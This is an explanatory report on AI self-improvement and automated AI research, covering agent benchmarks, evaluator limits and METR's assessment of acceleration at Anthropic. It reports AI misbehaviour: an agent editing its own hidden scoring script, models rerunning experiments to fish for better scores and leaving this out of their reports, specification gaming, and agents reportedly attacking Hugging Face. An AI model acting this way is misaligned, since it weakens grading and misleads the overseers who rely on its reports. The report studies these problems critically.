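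The starting agent's rate was 55% (21 of 38 cases). It fell to 39% (15 cases) halfway through the run and 32% (12 cases) at the end, compared with 39% (15 cases) for the expert-tuned agent. The fall is encouraging, but the final agent did better than the expert-tuned agent by only three cases. One possible cause of the fall is a reminder, which the loop added to every prompt for writing code, that hidden data will determine the model's score. The researchers did not establish which change was responsible.

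Hiding data from an agent does not fully separate it from its evaluator. In one of Weco's tasks, a single failed test case crashed the hidden scoring script, which then gave no credit for the others. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch fixed a real fault, but the system being evaluated produced it, and that system might have raised its score unfairly in the same way. People would need to review such edits separately, because they can't tell from a higher score whether an agent has improved its work or weakened the grading.

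### The evaluator as a ceiling

The evaluator also limits agents that don't cheat. Once two versions of the export agent pass every test, their scores can't show which is better. Well before that point, an improvement of one or two tasks may be indistinguishable from luck. If the tests ignore duplicated code, the loop doesn't select for agents that avoid it, and may discard one that spends extra time doing so.

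The need for an outside evaluator predates language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. Without his evaluation, the program could not have kept improving for long.

*The Red Queen hypothesis*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, describes a method in which the evaluator changes along with the agent. Alex Iacob, a member of the team, argues that the quality of the test limits how good the agent can become. The method keeps the evaluator fixed during each phase so scores remain comparable. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator can replace the old one if it does better on a set of examples with trusted answers. The system then deletes the old scores and judges agents with the new evaluator.

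The University of Cambridge team tried this on writing and reviewing scientific papers and on writing and grading mathematical proofs. A panel of AI judges accepted papers from the new writing agents 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as those from earlier self-improving agents. The new graders were 9% more accurate on examples with known answers. The grading result is stronger evidence, because the AI judges may share the writing agents' mistaken ideas of what makes a good paper. The team calls the work preliminary.

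The trusted examples are still a fixed evaluator, though of the grader rather than the agents. They can show that a new grader catches more of the errors people already know. If agents begin to produce proofs or programs that people struggle to judge, somebody will have to extend the examples, which may be as slow as the reviewing it was meant to replace.

Better proposals can help a self-improving agent more than better evaluation. The model that Lee and colleagues trained agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time at first and 93% after two rounds. But when they replaced the original model's judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, the search for workflows improved less than when GPT-5.5 also proposed the changes. At that stage, a shortage of good ideas limited the loop more than bad judgment did.

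The underlying model, which stays fixed, also limits how much an agent can improve. In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues had their agent improve itself on mathematics and science questions and found little gain. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the starting system averaged 76%. They suspect that some of the agent's added steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well. Weco's results also varied with the model. On ALE-Bench, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with the improved harness than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 did with the original one. On MLE-Bench, the improved harness made no clear difference to Fable 5.

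Training can raise the model's limit, but the gains may not carry over to other work. After two rounds of training on research tasks, Lee and colleagues' model scored 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 37.3% for the original model.

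## Tests of agents as AI researchers

In most of those experiments, agents rewrote the software around a model without changing the model itself. Building a better model takes research, and coding is only part of research. Suppose a team is training a small model to answer tax questions inside the accounting program, and the model keeps getting month-end rules wrong. An agent can write the training code and run it overnight. But first someone has to think of possible causes, such as too few month-end examples or a training method that rewards confident guesses, and design an experiment that could distinguish between them. Someone also has to decide whether a rise in the score from 71% to 73% is a real gain or luck, and whether to try an idea a fourth time after three failures.

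*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, divides this skill into strategic taste (picking the problem) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). Tests of agents vary in how much taste they require. Agents have done far better than people on some tests and had their work rejected outright on others.

### Speeding up training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

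The test stayed the same, so it is good evidence of progress between models. The comparison with people is less exact, because a researcher with several weeks might get well past 4 times. Real training code probably also has less waste than the test code, since engineers have already spent a long time tuning it.

Agents also do well in public contests of this kind. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set standard. They started from a tuned method that took 3,290 steps, and a human contestant had already claimed a record of 2,600. The agents had to find their own improvements, but they knew that a better method existed, which researchers seldom know when they decide whether to keep looking.

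### Designing experiments for a problem people chose

Anthropic left more of the work to agents in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with answers from a weaker one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. The measure of success was the share of a gap that they recovered:

R = (s − w) / (c − w)

In this formula, w is the weak model's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's score after training with the weak model's help. If w were 60% and c were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap between them would make s 64.6%, and recovering 97% would make it 79.4%.

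Two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, which cost about $18,000. Two people working full time for a week put in perhaps 80 hours between them, so the agents may have recovered more because they tried many more ideas, rather than because they chose better ones.

People had also picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That failure is the most serious limitation for self-improvement, because a training method that works only on small models can't help build the next large one.

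### Research taste as compute saved

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose experiments well. The model described an experiment, a fixed coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. The eight tasks included choosing training data and protecting a model against adversarial prompts. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent, and their best attempt on each task set the standard. Models and experts each had 40 hours on one AI chip per attempt.

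The score is a ratio of compute:

m = (compute the expert needed to reach a score) / (compute the model needed to reach it)

The comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. If an expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, m is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including the experts' pay. The best models' ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

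Final scores, measured against the experts' results, grew much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. One likely reason compute savings grew faster is that scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a model that ends only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling real gains from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so with the tax model it might have based its next five experiments on a two-point gain that would have disappeared in a second run.

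Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, and none had a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods more than invention.

For four tasks, the researchers hid the score and the scoring method, so two models had to judge their own progress. The older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had not done this version, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked this information. Opus 5.0 often built its own test from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on training data it had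 set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

### Choosing what to do next

TasteVal's tasks specified the problem, so they didn't test whether agents could choose one. Anthropic has tested a smaller choice, the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

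Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% figure doesn't mean the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The increase from one model to the next is more informative, though it relies on one Claude model's assessment of another.

Choosing whole projects is harder to test because people disagree about which are good. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (unrelated to TasteVal) has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. When experienced researchers first compared such proposals, they agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion and the removal of uncertain cases, human agreement with the final labels reached an estimated 77%. Fable 5, the best model tested, matched those labels 60% of the time. Agreement with experts is also only a proxy for a project's success, since nobody carried out the proposals.

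### Inventing a better training method

Better training methods are especially valuable for recursive self-improvement because every later model can inherit the gain. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours on one chip to improve the working training or model-editing method in each of ten research codebases. The agents could check a quick approximate score as often as they liked. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test that the agents could not use.

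On the benchmark's scale, 0 means the model has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the original method's result, and 1 is a perfect score. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original method to a perfect score. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below the original method or submitted nothing usable.

These scores look worse than they are because a perfect score on several tasks would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, which is impossible in practice. Chi and colleagues did not have human experts attempt the tasks, so the results don't show whether they would do better in four hours.

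Of the 263 agent submissions that made a classifiable change, 141 changed only settings such as the training time or the learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by altering what the training rewards. These scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, which explains part of the difference in scores. Agents also made them more often when they had more time to reason. The share rose from 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

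Some of the best submissions changed the task. In one codebase, a model learned a puzzle game by trial and error. Several agents realized they could compute the best moves and train the model to copy them, which gave perfect scores. This showed good judgment about the puzzle, but the approach wouldn't help with a problem whose solution nobody can compute.

*Can AI automate AI R&amp;D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared training methods invented by agents with one invented by humans, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI, which developed the test, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a new training method without internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

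Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% at equal running time because it slowed training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their best score, even though their reasoning identified the gain as false. Fable 5 wrote that one set of reruns was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. A company that used these agents would have to check every result before building on it, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

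SDPO is a hard standard to meet because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Many researchers with 3,000 chip-hours would also have failed to invent something as good. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same budget and count their failures too.

### Whole research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) came closer to how research usually works. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas, the characters it can take on. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for analyzing tables can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and chips for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote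 the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6.

The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They had read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, concluded that no such detector could exist, and spent the remaining days defending that claim.

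Feedback didn't help much. Each agent had a reviewing subagent that rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. But the main complaints were about tiny datasets and conclusions that didn't follow, which other experts can check in the reviews and in the files released for one of the papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness had most of the same problems, though it did spend its whole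 model budget in just over two days, mostly before it began testing its best idea at a larger scale.

Long projects can also fail when most of their steps succeed. Ai2's *astabench update spring 2026* (2026) describes a test in which agents turn a research idea into working code and a written report. The best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps but finished only 3% of the projects perfectly. Independent errors alone could produce a gap that large. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, all ten succeed in about 3% of projects (0.7¹⁰).

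### Why the results disagree

People chose the main question in all six tests below. The tests differ in how much the agent then had to decide, and in how soon it could find out that it had made a bad decision.

| Test | What the agents decided | Feedback during the work | Final evaluator | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-code speed-up | How to rewrite the code | Speed after every run | Timer and correctness checks | 52 times faster (Mythos Preview) |
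| Weak-to-strong supervision | Hypotheses and experiments | Results of experiments | Automatic score | 97% of gap recovered (Claude agents) |
| TasteVal | Experiments | Score after every experiment | Automatic score on hidden data | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency (Opus 5.5) |
| AI4AI-Bench | How to change a training method | Quick approximate score | Hidden automatic test | 0.250, where the original method scores 0.1 (Opus 5) |
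| Epoch's invention test | What method to invent | Results of training runs | Comparison with SDPO, checked by people | 15% of SDPO's gain (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Two unpublished papers | Hypotheses, evidence and when to start over | Experiments and AI reviews | The original authors | 2 out of 6 (Opus 4.8) |

Quick, reliable feedback explains much of the pattern. An agent that gets a score after each attempt can recover from a poor choice by trying something else. In the two paper projects, the agents first had to decide what would count as good evidence, and a bad decision at that stage undermined all the work that depended on it. TasteVal's version with hidden scores is the most direct evidence that feedback matters, since only the feedback and the task description changed.

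But a lack of feedback can't explain the poor result in Epoch's test, because the models could measure whether their methods worked. Small adjustments weren't enough to match the human method. TasteVal's tasks, by contrast, rewarded good combinations of existing ideas, so a model could beat the experts without inventing anything. A clear score helps an agent search among ideas it already has, but may not help when none of them is good enough.

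The models also differed. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the best experts and far below Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate the underlying model's ability.

### Would newer models do better?

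Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire. Some evidence supports this. Hiding the scores in TasteVal cut the ratio by about half for both an older and a newer model, so the newer one kept its lead. If the ratio also doubles every three months when scores are hidden, hiding them sets models back by only about three months. However, that estimate is based on four tasks and two models.

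Newer models also seem to attempt deeper changes. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fable 5 beat the record for training a small image classifier quickly, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made only shallow changes. The title also mentions specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, so a better record may come with more results that people need to check.

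Kirgis and colleagues cited as a weakness that models such as Opus 4.8 had failed to improve at a complex board game, even after 30 tries with written notes. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten games. Learning from failed games resembles learning from failed experiments, although a game gives much clearer feedback.

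Other recent results are less encouraging. Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult. In November, METR had models design new tests of AI systems, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. No model has met the standard for an employee on Epoch's office tasks, which include planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the leading models in October.

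The most direct test would be to repeat the two paper projects with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody has published such a test. Kirgis and colleagues plan runs on more papers, with models newer than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also argues that agents could greatly speed up AI development without good taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. People could choose the research directions while agents did nearly everything else. Chi and colleagues expect most of the compounding to come from better training methods, where agents have made only modest gains. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. The answer depends on how companies'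 researchers spend their time and what slows them down, so outside access to a company's own evidence, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), matters as much as another benchmark.

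## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies have data that no outside test can supply, including how much of their code is written by agents, how often researchers have to step in, and how good their unreleased models are. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these records in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's in more detail.

The records cover activity, task success and research progress, and each can change without the others. Suppose a team training a model to answer tax questions starts using agents. It runs 50 experiments a week instead of 10, and the agents carry out 45 of them correctly, but the model is still no better at applying month-end rules. Activity has risen fivefold and the task success rate is 90%, but the research has made no progress. Most published figures measure activity because it is the easiest to count.

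### Code and agent-hours

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, measured as the share of lines in production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

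Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that the untraced fifth of its code includes lines generated automatically by other programs. It would be wrong to attribute that whole fifth to people, because total output is eight times what it was before agents existed, and engineers would have to be typing 60% more code by hand than they did then.

Anthropic also says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Agents can use far more lines than a job needs, as they did in the first Fermat proof. Code volume has also risen sharply elsewhere. GitHub recorded about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the earlier rate, but software has clearly not improved 14 times as fast. Kwa (2026) infers from Anthropic's figure that agents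 at least double a researcher's output, but this assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Later figures are higher. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…* (2026) reports from a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions that month, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic's leaders had already put Claude's share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, while its share of merged production code was just over 80%. The apparent rise could come from a broader definition. Daily code per engineer would also have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, from 8 to over 45 times the 2024 level, so it needs checking whether both figures count the same thing.

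Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic says the work otherwise wouldn't have happened, so its value is the reduction in errors, not four years of saved labor. It is also a single success that Anthropic chose to report. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI contributions to research favor successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them.

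OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds up the running time of all agents in the company's research organization, including subagents, and counts eight hours as a workday. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

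An agent-hour is a poor measure of work done. An agent that repeats a failed command for an hour adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug, and a model that did the same jobs in half the time would lower the total. The average also doesn't show how much use varies between people. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. An average of 3.1 could mean that one person in ten kept 22 agents running all day and everyone else kept one. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers.

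More of these researchers now run four or more agents at once. OpenAI counts each person's daily peak, including subagents, so a short burst of parallel work is enough to qualify.

OpenAI then sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every type grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest type in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. The small share alone doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans, because a decision to drop a project takes only a sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

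There are some signs that agents remove real obstacles for researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in a main internal channel for technical help. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

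### What the companies count as success

Anthropic says that in May Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. This was up 50 percentage points from six months before. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

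To calculate the success rate, a separate Claude reads the record of each session and decides whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This method misses faults that appear a week later. An engineer who reads less of the agent's code will correct it less, which raises the success rate even if the code is no better. Engineers may also have learned which open-ended problems Claude can handle. These effects probably don't explain all of a 50-point rise, but they make the exact figure hard to interpret.

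OpenAI's success rates also rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. The company used an agent to classify each attempt and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic's method would not count a session that needed correction as a success, so the two companies' rates aren't comparable. Suppose agents finish 60 of 100 long tasks but need correction in 33 of those 60. The success rate is 60% if corrected sessions count as successes and 27% if they don't.

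In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, so the frequent interventions don't contradict the claim. But the claim is difficult to test because the definition doesn't specify how much direction is acceptable or how often the system must succeed. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

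In Anthropic's test of choosing next research steps, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the researcher's unproductive one 64% of the time. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

The check shows that the judge doesn't simply favor proposals written by a model, and how much the result depends on which moments were chosen. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups and the same rates applied, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher overall only if fewer than about a third of the researcher's decisions were strong. The judge knew how each session had turned out, which probably helped the model in the first group and the researcher in the second.

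In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. Leading a piece of work is a bigger role than writing its code, so this figure is more informative about human direction than a count of lines of code, but it doesn't measure how much the work contributed. If each project counted equally, a company whose staff led 20 projects could reach 26% by adding seven small ones for Claude to lead, while its staff kept leading the original 20.

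### Did AI make researchers four times as productive?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate such gains. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

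An earlier, shorter statement of this result appeared in the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objects that the card didn't explain what "productivity uplift" meant or how the survey was done. The most demanding reading is what the post calls serial labor acceleration. A value of four means that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all AI assistance but every employee could think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast.

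A researcher can honestly report a large gain without coming near that. Suppose she spends half her week on code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. A week's work now takes

0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 weeks,

so she works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Redwood Research guessed that the true acceleration across Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It had little public evidence to go on and described the guess as low-confidence.

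The difference matters because of what it implies for the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research assumes that research speed depends on labor L and on the compute available for experiments, C:

speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

If L rises to four and C stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The post attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. With the post's own guess of 1.55 for L, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3, whereas Anthropic had said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. These results depend heavily on the exponents, and Redwood Research considers a labor exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

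Redwood Research's objection to the survey is more convincing than its alternative number. A median answer of four can mean several things, and Anthropic's later explanation resolves only part of the ambiguity. Anthropic had used an earlier survey, in its February 2026 risk report, to support the opposite kind of claim, that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the earlier survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was low, but for other reasons.

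*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on Slack, a workplace chat program. By October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, even higher than in earlier answers. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Model test results avoid some of the problems with surveys because they measure what a company's research has produced. But they arrive late, since, as METR notes, an acceleration becomes visible only once a model has the new capabilities.

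METR's November assessment combined such results with internal records. Anthropic invited the nonprofit while preparing to list its shares, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. METR received training metrics, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, among other data, according to its own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

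Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The result is an acceleration factor, the present rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period:

A = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before)

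METR estimates A at 1.9, which implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in the latest year. The estimate varies with the analysis.

| Basis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

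The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out modeling choices such as the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty. Changing that assumption moves the estimate to anywhere between 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, and 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR also had to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. If an index that used to rise by 10 points a year rose by 19 in the latest year, progress may now run at 19 points a year, or one unusually good model may have added nine points before the old pace resumed. Data from public models alone could not rule out a single jump, because Mythos Preview could have been one. METR added unreleased models, dated by when most employees could use them, and these made a lasting change look more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, they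 raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published to 1.9.

A slow reference period would make the acceleration look larger. If the old pace had been 13.5 points a year in this example, 19 points would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR offers two explanations for its lower figure of 1.4 with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, in which case 1.9 may still be right.

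Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. However, many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to work without a clear answer. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but the evidence that the rate doubled, rather than rising to 1.4 times the earlier rate, depends much more on records that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

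### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If a company's pace has doubled, and the effects of AI and other causes are additive, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. If its pace has actually risen to only 1.3 times the earlier pace, AI accounts for about 0.24 of the extra 0.3.

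METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Brinsa reports that one researcher interviewed used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tries far more ideas, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the change was due to AI.

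In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's explanation overlooked growth in the compute researchers use to test ideas, which is separate from the compute used to train the finished model. If AI lets researchers set up four times as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy the compute to run them. After accounting for that growth, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

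Under Redwood Research's formula, quadrupling labor alone makes research about 2.15 times as fast, while quadrupling experiment compute as well makes it four times as fast. AI could be the underlying cause of the additional gain, because Anthropic might not have bought the compute without faster researchers. But a shortage of chips, or a rule limiting compute for experiments, would remove much of that gain. Tadepalli's argument therefore shows that the acceleration may depend on compute, even if better agents set it off.

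The same formula can be applied to METR's result. If AI alone made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, without extra compute for experiments, labor would have to be about 4.2 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses different assumptions and arrives at perhaps ten times. Both figures make a fourfold acceleration of labor look much less extreme than it did in the spring, but they don't show that Anthropic's staff were right in March, because METR's assessment covers October, when the staff had stronger models. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Redwood Research's post uses, had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

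None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, the acceleration comes mainly from people getting more done with AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

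### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could list the subjects of this evidence but not publish what it showed. The subjects included intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Cotra notes that the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

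Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is believable, since a more efficient training method is valuable to competitors, but the redactions also let the company decide which parts of the case the public sees. Even full publication might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

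METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

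AI companies have conflicting interests when they report how much AI speeds up their work. Rapid progress appeals to investors and customers, and OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about its business. But evidence that AI is speeding up its own development can lead to regulation or trigger a company's own safety commitments. When OpenAI published its figures, it was already under scrutiny for a July incident in which, Fortune (2026) reports, its agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

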